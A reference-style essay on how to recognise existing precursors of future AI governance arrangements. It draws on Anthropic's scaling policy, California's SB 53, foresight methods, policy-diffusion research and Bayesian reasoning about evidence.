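# Identifying existing precursors of future AI governance arrangements

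## What a precursor of a governance arrangement is

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it would test its models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found them (Anthropic, 2023). In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a document of this kind. At the start of the law, the legislature explains that major developers already published such frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

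Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. Its policy is a safety framework, which is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The 2023 policy is easy to identify as a precursor of the 2025 law in hindsight, but recognising a precursor while the outcome is still open is harder and requires carefully defined terms.

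A governance arrangement is a set of rules, bodies and practices that settles who may do what with AI, who checks, and who can stop it. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic settled all three itself. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), described a formal directive of its board and a compliance officer who reported to a panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. Under SB 53, the developer still writes the framework, but it must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and faces civil penalties if it violates the law.

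The dominant arrangement is the one that governs most advanced AI development in practice. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. An arrangement could become dominant even if no single authority is in charge. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance today as polycentric, a term taken from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, meaning that there are many centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities and none has the final say on everything. The definition includes "in practice" because even a strict law governs little if nobody enforces it. Gasser cites a study of China's rules on generative AI that found a wide gap between the written law and the authorities' willingness to enforce it.

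A precursor is an existing, partial instance of an arrangement that could later become dominant. It may also stay small or disappear, although in ordinary speech the word implies that the successor has already arrived. SB 53 is still a precursor because it is the law of only one American state.

### Analogies, proposals, trends and forecasts

An analogy is an arrangement in another field that people use as a model for AI. Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Amodei said that the company modelled these loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling biological materials. The AI safety levels are a precursor, but the biosafety levels, although already in use, are only an analogy because they govern microbes and would not cover AI models even if the system grew. Gasser notes that proposals for new AI institutions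 draw on climate, finance and nuclear energy in the same way. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, lists lessons from history, rules that already apply to AI, and policy proposals under three separate headings.

A proposal describes an arrangement that nobody has yet run. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No one has operated this ban, so there is no record of how an inspector would apply it or how a company would respond. A proposal becomes a precursor when somebody tries it on a small scale. Amodei credits the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. These policies were a proposal until September 2023, when Anthropic became the first major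 AI company to publish one.

Some proposals have working precursors for only some of their provisions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress and that borrows language from California's AI laws. The draft's safety plans, incident reports and threshold for serious danger (more than 50 people killed or badly injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) have working counterparts in California's SB 53. The draft would also let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model, a power that SB 53 does not include. Evidence from California is therefore relevant to some of the bill's clauses but hardly to others.

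A trend in technology differs from a precursor because it contains no rule and gives nobody the authority to check or stop anything. It can, however, change what an existing rule covers. Amodei said in 2023 that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and if training runs grew at Amodei's rate, a developer whose largest run was a tenth of that size would cross that threshold in about thirteen months. Somebody would still have to set up a licensing system before governments could license a handful of companies, so rising training costs alone are not enough to conclude that they will.

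Forecasts are the easiest to confuse with precursors, because people often cite a precursor to support a forecast. An observer can check now whether a precursor exists, but has to wait to learn whether a forecast is right. For example, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, written after the US midterm elections of November 2026, predicts that laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will continue to set the compliance baseline for AI companies. Anyone can read those laws today, but whether they remain the baseline depends partly on Congress. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would override some state rules on AI.

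### How an early instance can be partial

A precursor may cover few actors. Anthropic's policy covered only Anthropic, which wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and would like all frontier developers to do the same. SB 53 covers more developers, but still not many. It requires developers to publish a framework only if they have trained, or begun to train, a model above the computation threshold and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers above the threshold with less revenue only have to provide a shorter transparency report and report incidents. But the number of actors covered can be misleading, because so few companies build frontier models that a rule for half a dozen of them may cover nearly all frontier development, while a rule for thousands of ordinary software firms may cover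 none of it.

An early instance may also perform only some of an arrangement's functions. Writing rules, checking compliance and stopping a dangerous project are separate jobs, and checking is often missing. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date that left the young auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The enacted law requires less of large developers, who must describe their approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors took part.

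The dialogue on AI between the United States and China is even more limited. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments expect to exchange good practice in testing models before release and have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Nothing in that account would let either government inspect or halt the other's models.

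Finally, an early instance may lack binding force, which comes in degrees. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, if its safety procedures fell behind. The board's directive bound the staff, but the company had made the commitment to itself and could revise it. SB 53 adds a state penalty but still leaves developers much control over their commitments. A large developer must comply with its own framework, but it chooses much of what the framework contains and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

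Closing one of these gaps can leave another open or widen it. Lawmakers may drop a function to win the votes for binding force, and a voluntary scheme may sign up every large company because it requires little of them. Saying which gaps remain in a precursor is therefore more useful than judging how complete it is overall.

### How an early instance can grow

The simplest way for a precursor to develop is to cover more actors or more subjects. California's SB 53 allows for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The legislature also noted in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Talks between governments can expand faster. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed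 on the incident channel in September 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that by 20 November they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The later agreement extended only the subject matter and added no way to check that either side complies.

Another route is copying, in which others build their own versions and the original stays as it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and Gasser names the European Union's AI Act as the inspiration for a Brazilian bill. Gasser also describes how such borrowing happens, from informal calls and working groups to standards committees and industry lobbying in several countries at once. He doubts that rules can be copied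 intact, since each country's existing laws and habits limit what it can adopt. A copy may therefore keep the original's name and outline but lose the part that made it work.

A precursor can also become law, as company safety frameworks did in California after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. Amodei called his company's policy a "prototype" for regulation in 2023 and wanted governments to turn the best parts of such policies into testing and auditing regimes. California's law includes publishing and reporting requirements but no compulsory audit. Federal law may go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both American parties for bills that would make frameworks compulsory.

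Outsiders are most likely to miss the route of reuse, in which a new body takes over the staff and methods of an older one. The older body may close, or carry on with other work, while its test procedures and the people who know how to run them move elsewhere. The US-China dialogue is a mild example of something similar, because it reused a meeting format. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Someone who searched in the summer of 2026 only for bodies with "AI" in their names would have missed the trade talks.

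### Why people look for precursors

One reason to look for precursors is that people rarely build institutions from nothing. Gasser observes that the default response to a disruptive technology is to apply the old structures to it, and *Advanced AI Governance* makes the related point that existing rules limit the room for new ones. If that is right, some parts of any future arrangement probably already exist. The support for this is fairly loose, though, because Gasser offers a general observation without a count of cases. He also gives an example of a new institution that the internet brought about, ICANN, which manages internet domain names. A search for precursors will miss any arrangement that is newly invented.

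The other, more practical reason is that an early arrangement should be easier to change, because fewer people have organised their work around it. This is more an argument than a finding, but the opening case illustrates it. Anthropic issued its policy as version 1.0 and promised that it would evolve, whereas changing SB 53 now requires persuading a legislature. By the same reasoning, a careless early choice may become just as hard to undo once people rely on it.

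Much of the interest in precursors comes from foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, without claiming to predict which will happen. Foresight usually produces scenarios, each a detailed account of one plausible future, to be considered together. A scenario in which outside auditors control the release of AI models is easier to examine if some auditors are already at work, because the writer can start from what they do and ask what would have to change. How strongly their current work supports the scenario is a separate question, which depends on what became of similar early arrangements elsewhere.

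### Who governs advanced AI in December 2026

AI developers mostly govern themselves, under state disclosure laws in the United States and a patchwork of other rules. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, but AP describes it as voluntary and reports no consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may move faster than Congress, even though Democrats won both chambers in November. Trump can still veto bills that Congress passes. The federal government does use binding power over chips, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The European Union has its AI Act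 and China has its own rules for generative AI services, but the two governments in Washington and Beijing have little between them beyond the new dialogue. No arrangement is clearly dominant. The closest is self-government by a few companies, with public authorities mostly receiving reports, and several of the people who run those companies have said this autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising them.

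## How researchers find early instances

No international body licenses large AI training runs, so searching for the parts of a licensing system is more promising than searching for a complete one. Such a system would need a register of planned runs, a threshold for which runs count as large, inspectors who check what developers report, and an authority that can refuse permission. Any of these may already exist on a small scale, even if the people running it have never thought of it as part of a licensing system.

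Once researchers have split an arrangement into functions, they know what to look for. To decide where to look, they can draw on foresight work and on studies of policy diffusion, the spread of a policy because one government's adoption influences another's. Foresight practitioners search for early signs of every kind of change, mostly by reading widely and questioning people. Political scientists study policy diffusion using records of which governments adopted which laws and when.

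### Searching by stage of growth

Graham Molitor, an American futurist, developed emerging issues analysis in the 1970s. In *The hatching of public opinion* (1977), he argued that muddling through was too erratic, costly and dangerous a way to make sound public policy, and that people should carefully anticipate problems instead.

Molitor assumed that public issues follow an S-curve. At first only one or two people, often on the margins of a field, talk about an issue. If it catches on, attention grows slowly, then quickly, levels off once the issue has its own officials, budgets and laws, and may later decline. To find an issue early, a researcher therefore has to know where new issues appear.

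Mature issues are common in newspapers, sermons and the speeches of elected officials. Issues that are still growing appear in specialist journals, databases and think-tank reports, because by then experts have enough data to plot a trend. The earliest issues are much harder to find because most established experts have never heard of them, so practitioners look for them among graduate students, unpopular thinkers and people whose work is borderline legal.

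The Manoa School of Futures Studies in Hawaii has taught the method for decades. Its scanners look for novelties, which are ideas that nobody has mentioned before, and for patterns, which are ideas that recur across disciplines, cultures and languages. They write each find as a blunt statement with a date by which the issue could have a large effect. An entry might read, "By 2040, no company may train a large AI model without an international licence." They then add the evidence and one or more scenarios of how the issue might develop. They write bluntly to see how people react. If experts nod, the scanners conclude that the issue is already a trend or a mature problem. Issues that experts laugh at stay on the list, and the organisation that ordered the scan decides whether to pay someone to track them.

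Ridicule is a poor filter on its own, since experts also laugh at ideas that deserve it, and practitioners admit that some of their finds turn out to be ridiculous. The method also needs some adjustment for governance, because an issue can begin as one person's idea but a precursor is already operating. Somebody has drafted rules, hired staff or signed a contract, and a scanner can look for traces of this in board resolutions, job advertisements and procurement notices. Before Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, the best place to look was the Alignment Research Center, where a scanner would have found only a proposal.

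Molitor also watched leading jurisdictions, or bellwethers, which are countries or states that tend to adopt policies before others do. His main example was Sweden, which his chapter *Sweden* (1979), on consumer and alcohol policy, presented as a bellwether of future policy trends. Leading jurisdictions are useful because researchers can read their laws in full, including exemptions and penalties, before anyone drafts a similar law at home. It is harder to establish whether Sweden really leads, but research on American states suggests how one might test it.

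### Weak signals and the survey of 790 people

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early, ambiguous signs of possible change that are not yet widely noticed. Practitioners call these signs weak signals, a term the management scholar Igor Ansoff introduced in 1975. *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017) divides the work into three phases. Scanners gather information continuously, assess what it implies for the future, and pass the results to decision-makers. Gathering is fairly easy, but assessment often goes wrong. Scanners collect more than they can process and tend to keep whatever agrees with their existing beliefs. Many also hold junior posts and do not know what worries senior managers.

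Asking a large number of people makes the result depend less on a few scanners. The UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council used a Delphi survey, in which people answer over several rounds and stay anonymous to avoid pressure to agree with their colleagues. The organisers sent 6,000 invitations and received answers from 790 people in 132 countries between May and July 2023. Each person could submit up to three early signs of change, in their own words and with evidence. Three teams of analysts sorted the 1,200 entries into 29 clusters, and 42 specialists then examined the clusters against four contrasting scenarios for 2050.

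This work produced 280 candidate signals. In the second round, 512 of the original respondents rated how likely the candidates were, how large their impact would be and when they might take full effect. A signal reached the shortlist if it ranked in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, or if at least five respondents flagged it as a wild card. An expert panel chose the final 20 from the shortlist, trying to balance subjects and regions.

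The ranking shows what a large and varied group thought worth watching. The ratings are opinions about events that mostly lie in the future, so they cannot show that any of the 20 changes will happen, or that these changes matter more than the 260 that dropped out. Agreement among respondents adds little evidence, since people who read the same journals can make the same mistakes. Only about 13% of those invited took part in the first round, and the organisers acknowledge that their expert panel had few members from low-income countries. The panel also wanted a balanced list, so the final 20 are not simply the 20 highest-scoring changes.

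Another problem with filtering by likelihood is that, by the Manoa School's test, a change most experts consider likely is no longer a weak signal. Several of the 20 were already well known, including antimicrobial resistance, which the World Health Organization had counted among the top ten threats to global health, and the growth of fossil fuel subsidies.

Finally, 24 members of the panel scored how strongly each signal would promote or restrict each of the others, on a scale from plus three to minus three. By these scores, the most influential signal was decision-making that is increasingly detached from scientific evidence. The scores are opinions too, but they give a researcher some idea of which changes to watch together. One of the 20 signals is the effect of AI on human agency, and another is the military use of AI and robotics. Both describe dangers, so a researcher looking for precursors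 of AI governance would still have to find out separately who, if anyone, has begun to govern them.

### Working back from a possible future

A search has more direction if the researcher first describes the future arrangement they hope to find early signs of. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) explains a workshop method of the same name that does this in its second step. The first horizon is the present way of doing things, the third is the system that eventually replaces it, and the second is the turbulent period of experiments in between. Participants first describe how the present system is failing. They then imagine a replacement and look for "pockets of the future in the present", which are concrete examples of the new way of working at the edges of the old system. After that, they list the innovations already under way and decide which features of the old system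 to keep.

Sharpe and colleagues illustrate the steps with a Scottish local authority that was preparing for a new school curriculum. Participants discussed how digital teaching was changing the role of the classroom, and imagined schools in which children took more responsibility for their learning and teachers were learners too. They then looked for existing examples in local schools and in education systems abroad. In such a workshop, a group produces a map of the three horizons with examples on it, and can draw a rough one in a few hours.

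The method also separates innovations that help a new system emerge from those that the old system absorbs. Solar panels could turn consumers into producers and weaken the large energy companies, or those companies could take control of the panels. Similarly, AI companies' safety frameworks could make it easier to introduce outside control of developers, or they could make self-regulation respectable enough to last. Reading a framework can't settle which will happen, but researchers can also watch who checks compliance and who pays them.

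Sharpe and colleagues draw on about 180 uses of the method and say they are not testing its effectiveness. One likely weakness is that participants imagine a future they hope for, so the pockets they find will mostly be things they like. A group that hopes for open international cooperation on AI could easily overlook the early stages of secret state control.

Rowe and colleagues have participants imagine bad outcomes as well as good ones. They reviewed 22 studies that combined scanning with scenarios and found that only six gave any detail on how to identify a weak signal. Their own procedure works backwards in six steps:

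1. Participants list the organisation's objectives.
2. They imagine an extreme but plausible success and an extreme but plausible failure for each objective.
3. They trace the chain of causes that could lead to each outcome.
4. They look for a different chain that would lead to the same outcome.
5. They ask whether the outcome could be more extreme than they first thought, and if so they repeat the two previous steps.
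6. They mark the earliest events in every chain as the warning signs to scan for.

A British university tried this while the government had a fragile majority and was negotiating Brexit. One failure that participants imagined was a financial loss of more than 5% of turnover. They traced one chain back from such a loss to a new Labour government that abolished tuition fees without fully replacing the money, then to an early general election, and finally to a stalemate in the Brexit negotiations or a lost by-election. These last two became the signs to watch. Both occurred in 2019, as did an early election, but the Conservatives won it, so the rest of the chain did not follow and tuition fees stayed.

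Rowe and colleagues acknowledge some other limits of the procedure. It works only if the future in question has already left some trace in the present. They also warn against scanning with conventional, ready-made scenarios, because an organisation that watches for a few familiar futures may feel prepared for any future. However, their case for the backward method relies partly on hindsight. They argue that a British mortgage lender could have identified borrowers' difficulty in paying as a warning sign at the end of 2007, which is easier to say now that everyone knows what happened to house prices.

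### Tracing how laws spread

Political scientists begin with dates. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, collected the years in which American states adopted twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights. She wanted to know whether the spread of a law follows a regular curve, and tested a model in which states that have the law influence those that do not:

ΔA = b × A × (L − A)

A is the share of states that already have the law, and ΔA is the further share that adopts it over the next year. L is the largest share that will ever adopt it, and b measures how strongly adopters influence the rest. Adoption is slow at first because few states have the law, and slow at the end because few potential adopters remain. For fair housing laws, Gray estimated b at 0.32 and L at 0.391, which is about 19 of the 48 states in her study. These figures imply roughly 0.45 new adoptions a year when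 10% of states have the law, 0.59 when 20% have it, and 0.22 when 35% have it. The running total therefore follows an S-curve much like Molitor's.

The model accounts for between 94% and 99.8% of the variation for each of the twelve laws. But a model without any influence between states that have adopted a law and states that haven't fits almost as well, because the number of states with a law is always close to the number the year before. Adding the influence made a statistically significant difference for six of the twelve laws, and for none of the three on civil rights.

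Mothers' aid, a payment for families with dependent children, spread differently. Eighteen states adopted it in 1913, only the second year of its spread. Gray found that the Progressive Party had averaged 15.2% of the vote in those states' previous elections for governor, compared with 6.5% in the states that adopted later. This could be spurious diffusion, in which governments react separately to the same conditions but appear to copy one another.

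People tracking a new law most want to know L, the final level of adoption, but they can estimate it well only after adoption starts to slow. A law with three early adoptions could go on to reach every state or stop at four. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, give the example of the Health Care Compact, an agreement between states that would have asked Congress to give them authority over healthcare. It had four members, all conservative states, when researchers studied it in 2016.

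The reasons for adoption can also change along the curve. A 2018 study by Mallinson and another colleague found that medical marijuana laws spread through ideological channels, but the pattern disappeared when the two repeated the study with more years of data. Mallinson and Jansa mention AI laws in the American states as a current case where nobody knows how much of the curve researchers have seen.

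Other researchers have tried to work out which states copy which. In *Persistent Policy Pathways*, Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) applied an algorithm for data on anything that spreads, such as illnesses or news stories, to the adoption dates of 187 policies. Oregon may adopt one policy soon after California by coincidence, but if it does so with many policies, the algorithm can infer a tie from California to Oregon, as long as the tie helps to explain adoptions that other ties do not. For each year from 1960 to 2009, Desmarais and colleagues used the previous 35 years of adoptions to infer a network of 300 ties, out of 2,450 possible among 50 states.

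Earlier researchers had nearly always assumed that states copy their neighbours, but only 10% to 20% of the inferred ties joined neighbouring states. California and New York were prominent sources, as in older rankings, and so was Florida, which those rankings had placed 12th or 13th. Florida was the first adopter less often than the other two, but when it was first, California and New York often never adopted the policy, so the algorithm traced later adoptions to Florida. A researcher who followed only California and New York would have missed many of these policies.

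As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for "modeled after a" or "modeled after an" followed by a state's name. States with more outgoing ties in the network also appeared in more of these stories. The correlation was 0.70, or about 0.5 on a scale that reduces the weight of California and New York. This is reasonable support for the network as a whole, but it provides little evidence about any single tie.

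Later work has expanded both the data and the methods. *SPID*, by Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues, collects 728 state policies, and *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* combines the search for ties between governments with the standard statistical model of why they adopt a policy. But an adoption date still shows only who acted first, and a later adopter may never have read the earlier law.

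Comparing the wording of bills can help researchers work out whether one drew on another. They typically remove the standard phrases that most legislatures use, break each bill into short runs of words and have a computer look for passages that two bills share. A long shared passage is good evidence of a connection, and the bills' dates suggest which one influenced the other. Researchers cannot tell from this comparison alone whether one legislature copied the other or both used a lobby group's model bill, and they will miss ideas that drafters borrowed but reworded. The method would probably detect the language that Anthropic's draft federal bill borrows from California's AI laws.

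Researchers can also use text before a bill exists. *Policy Diffusion* uses 52,000 newspaper paragraphs on anti-smoking laws to examine how people in each American state defined the issue, and whether this depended on laws that other states in its network had already adopted. If so, a new way of talking about an issue could reach a state before the legislation does, and researchers could look for it in the local press.

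### Are leading jurisdictions picked in hindsight?

To show that Sweden leads, researchers would have to count the Swedish policies that nobody copied as well as those that spread. If they trace only the policies that spread, any place where one began can look like a leader. Research on the American states has a similar weakness. Mallinson and Jansa note that most studies sample policies that many states adopted, which leaves out the failures of supposed leaders.

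Gray's data allow a better test. If leadership is a lasting trait, states that adopt one law early should adopt others early too. Gray ranked the states by adoption date for each of the twelve laws and compared all 66 pairs of rankings. Only eleven pairs had a correlation of 0.5 or more, and sixteen had a negative correlation. California and New York tied for first place overall, but their average ranks differed widely by subject. On education, California ranked about 6 and New York about 19, while on civil rights California ranked about 26 and New York about 3. South Dakota came last overall but was among the first ten states to adopt one of the laws.

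Leadership was steadier within some subjects than others. The average correlation was 0.67 among the civil rights laws, 0.41 among the welfare laws and 0.17 among the education laws, which spread over a much longer period. The hindsight objection is therefore strong against the idea of a general leader for all times and subjects, but weaker against a claim about one subject over a few decades.

Later researchers have partly solved the hindsight problem. Desmarais and colleagues predicted each year's policy adoptions using only those from earlier years. But they chose the 35-year window and the number of ties by checking which settings fitted best over the whole period, so a little hindsight remains. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) is closer to what a searcher needs. It describes most diffusion research as retrospective, and uses traits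 of a policy's early adopters, such as their wealth, ideology and past innovativeness, to forecast whether the policy will become federal law.

Agreement between rankings of early-adopting states is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of this work uses overlapping records. *A Novel Approach to Participant-Level Influence Calculation in Viral Cascades* (2023) ranks the states by their influence as early adopters across 724 policies from 1691 to 2017, and its top-ranked states generally match those in earlier work. But an average over three centuries hides the changes that Gray found.

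Researchers can reduce the problem by naming their leading jurisdictions before they search. They should give a reason for each choice that applies to the subject, and record any measures it adopts that no other jurisdiction copies. For AI, they can justify naming California by more than its reputation, since several frontier developers have their headquarters there. This is a good reason to search California first but a much weaker reason to expect other governments to follow it. AI law is too new for anyone to know whether leadership will be steady, as it was on civil rights, or scattered, as it was on education.

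### A worked search: licensing large training runs

For the licensing system, a researcher can begin with registration and ask who already has to tell an authority about a large training run, or about something that would reveal one. Statutes are the first place to look. A developer that publishes a framework under California's SB 53 indicates that it has crossed the law's size limits, although the law does not require it to register each run in advance. Records unrelated to AI law may also be useful. Large runs need large data centres, so planning authorities and electricity companies often hear about the buildings long before training begins. Cloud companies also keep records of who rents their chips. The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting restricted chips through data centres abroad will be hard to enforce unless somebody collects such records, so researchers can also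 look at how it is enforced.

Thresholds are the easiest part to find because they are written as numbers. A text search for SB 53's 10^26 operations and the phrases around it should turn up other bills with the same threshold, and their dates would suggest where the threshold originated. The yearly recommendations of California's Department of Technology would show early whether the threshold is about to change.

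Inspection of AI models may begin without a law requiring it. The first inspectors could be contractors or outside researchers whom a company has given access, and evidence of their work would appear in contracts, published test reports and job advertisements. Government testing bodies may also have carried out early inspections, so their records are worth searching. Once a researcher finds an inspector, the important details are who chose the inspector, what the inspector is allowed to see and whether the company can stop the inspection.

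To find a power to refuse, the researcher should ask who has actually stopped something. Export officials can refuse a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, which may prevent a training run that nobody has examined. The court-ordered halt in Anthropic's draft bill does not count yet, because the bill is not law. The researcher can also use the backward method, imagining that an international body has refused a training run for the first time and asking what happened before that. One chain of events might lead back to a serious accident, and another to two rival governments alerting each other to incidents. The new channel between the United States and China would be an early event in the second chain.

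Most countries have many registers, permits and inspectors, so a researcher who accepts all of them will too easily find precursors of almost anything. Inspectors should count only if they already deal with advanced AI, which excludes an aviation inspector, who is merely analogous to a future AI inspector.

The four parts form a licensing system only if they are connected, so the researcher should list the connections alongside the parts and search for both. Registering a run above the threshold would have to lead to an inspection, and the authority would have to use the inspector's report to decide whether to refuse the run. For the system to be international, governments would also have to accept a refusal as binding on their own companies. In California, a developer that crosses the threshold has to publish and report certain information, but no one decides whether the run may go ahead.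 Export officials decide on chip sales rather than training runs. At the end of 2026, a researcher would still find most of these connections missing.

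## How much an early instance tells us

A search for the parts of a licensing system might find a threshold in one law and a few inspectors working under contract for a company. Whether finding them makes an international licensing system more likely, and by how much, depends on how often similar parts appear without such a system ever following.

### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. For a precursor, a researcher takes the chance that the arrangement will become dominant and multiplies it by the chance of seeing a particular sign if it does. The researcher then divides the result by the overall chance of seeing the sign, whether or not the arrangement becomes dominant. With D for "the arrangement becomes dominant" and S for the sign, the rule is:

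P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(D | S) is the probability of dominance given the sign. P(D) is the prior, the probability of dominance before anyone looks for the sign.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher gives an arrangement a 10% chance of becoming dominant, which means it becomes dominant in 100 of 1,000 imagined futures. A sign that is easy to produce, such as a joint statement in which ministers praise the idea, appears in 80% of those 100 futures and 40% of the other 900. The sign therefore appears in 440 futures (80 plus 360), and the arrangement becomes dominant in 80 of them. Seeing the sign raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

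A sign that requires a sacrifice, such as a government stopping one of its own projects because the rules require it, might appear in 50% of the futures in which the arrangement wins and 5% of the others. Seeing this sign alone leaves 50 futures in which the arrangement wins and 45 in which it does not, so the probability of winning is 53%. Even when the arrangement wins, this sign is less common than the one that requires little sacrifice, but it is far more informative because it rarely appears when the arrangement does not win.

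The quickest way to compare signs is to divide each sign's two percentages, which gives its likelihood ratio. The ratio is 2 for the sign that is easy to produce (80/40) and 10 for the one that is hard to produce (50/5). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9 with the easy sign and 10 to 9 with the hard one.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If ministers will not even praise the idea, there remain only 20 futures in which the arrangement becomes dominant and 540 in which it does not, so the probability of dominance falls below 4%. Signs that take little effort, such as praise, are often more informative when absent than when present, because an arrangement on its way to dominance should produce plenty of them.

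Nobody can measure these percentages for AI governance, and the resulting probability depends heavily on them. If the costly sign appeared in 15% of the futures where the arrangement does not prevail, instead of 5%, it would raise the probability to only 27%. The arithmetic is still worth doing because the researcher has to write down how often the sign would appear in those futures, a number that people who cite a precursor in support of a forecast usually leave out.

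### Why a copied law is not a second sign

Suppose one American state passes a law on frontier AI and a neighbouring state then passes almost the same text. The researcher can treat the two laws as independent signs only if, within each kind of future, the first law makes the second neither more nor less likely. In that case, if each law had a likelihood ratio of 2, the researcher could multiply the odds by 2 twice, and the probability would rise from 10% to 31%.

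If the neighbour copies most of what the original state does, its law might follow in 90% of the futures where the arrangement wins and also in 90% of those where it does not. The ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 18%. If the neighbour is slightly more selective, and copies in 90% of the futures where the arrangement wins and 75% of the others, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to 21%. Ten such copies may be weaker evidence than one government that studied the problem independently and reached the same answer.

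Copying is common enough for this to matter. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) compared the wording of 211 trade agreements, each between two parties (countries or blocs such as the European Union), with that of agreements already in existence. The median agreement shared 69% of its text with its closest match. The mean was 58%, because a minority of agreements shared very little with any other.

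When Allee and Elsig counted whole matching sentences instead of every shared run of five or more words, the average overlap fell by only about 10%. According to the abstract of their later, published version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), a hundred or more agreements take at least 80% of their contents from a single earlier treaty.

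Nearly all of the heaviest copying in the 2015 paper was by countries or blocs reusing their own treaties. Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova overlap by 99%. Counting them as separate endorsements of the same rules by two governments would mostly count Albania twice. Drafters also do not always read the text they copy. Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru lists the goods and services that Colombia would open to foreign bidders, apparently left over from Canada's negotiations with Colombia at about the same time.

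Rates of copying vary between fields. *Main Act or Side Show?* (Alschner, Elsig and Wüthrich, 2022) examined model texts that international institutions publish for governments to use. Treaties protecting foreign investment were less than 40% similar to these models on average. Earlier research had found that tax treaties borrow about 70% of their text from the model published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A tax treaty's resemblance to the OECD model is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the model's popularity. It is somewhat more surprising when an investment treaty resembles a model.

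Parts of a proposed arrangement can also spread through copying even if the arrangement itself is never adopted. In the 1960s, the OECD tried to negotiate a single convention on foreign property, but the United States gave it little support and southern European countries opposed it. The OECD published the text as a draft in 1967. Alschner and colleagues found key clauses from it in hundreds of later investment treaties. The effort failed to produce a worldwide convention but succeeded in spreading its rules, so a researcher has to say in advance which outcome counts as success.

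A copy can matter even when it adds almost no evidence, because it extends the rules to more companies and people and may make further copies more likely.

### Four working tests

The four tests below are this reference's own summary, and nobody has validated them as a set. They are meant to help a researcher distinguish signs that required substantial effort or sacrifice from those that required little, when no reliable percentages exist.

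An early arrangement tells us more if it already performs the function in question, and a body can meet for years without doing its job. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Julia Gray (2026) suggests tracking an organisation's meetings separately from its output, and comparing both with its own past record. The Caribbean Community, which dates from 1973, regularly issues plans and communiqués, but its members often fail to carry them out. In the smaller Organization of Eastern Caribbean States, regional institutions draft legislation and coordinate how members apply it. The smaller body would be the better precursor of a regional government, although it is less well known.

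How much an early instance tells us depends partly on whether it binds people who would otherwise behave differently. In the nineteenth century, European workers paid into mutual aid societies, private funds that covered sickness, accidents or funerals. *Prerequisites Versus Diffusion* (Collier and Messick, 1975) describes how some governments offered free postage or tax exemptions to societies that accepted regulation. A well-run society could accept the offer without changing anything, and a fraudulent one could decline it. Prussia went further in 1854 and made membership compulsory for workers in mines, quarries and salt works. That law covered only a few trades, but it reached workers who would not have joined by themselves.

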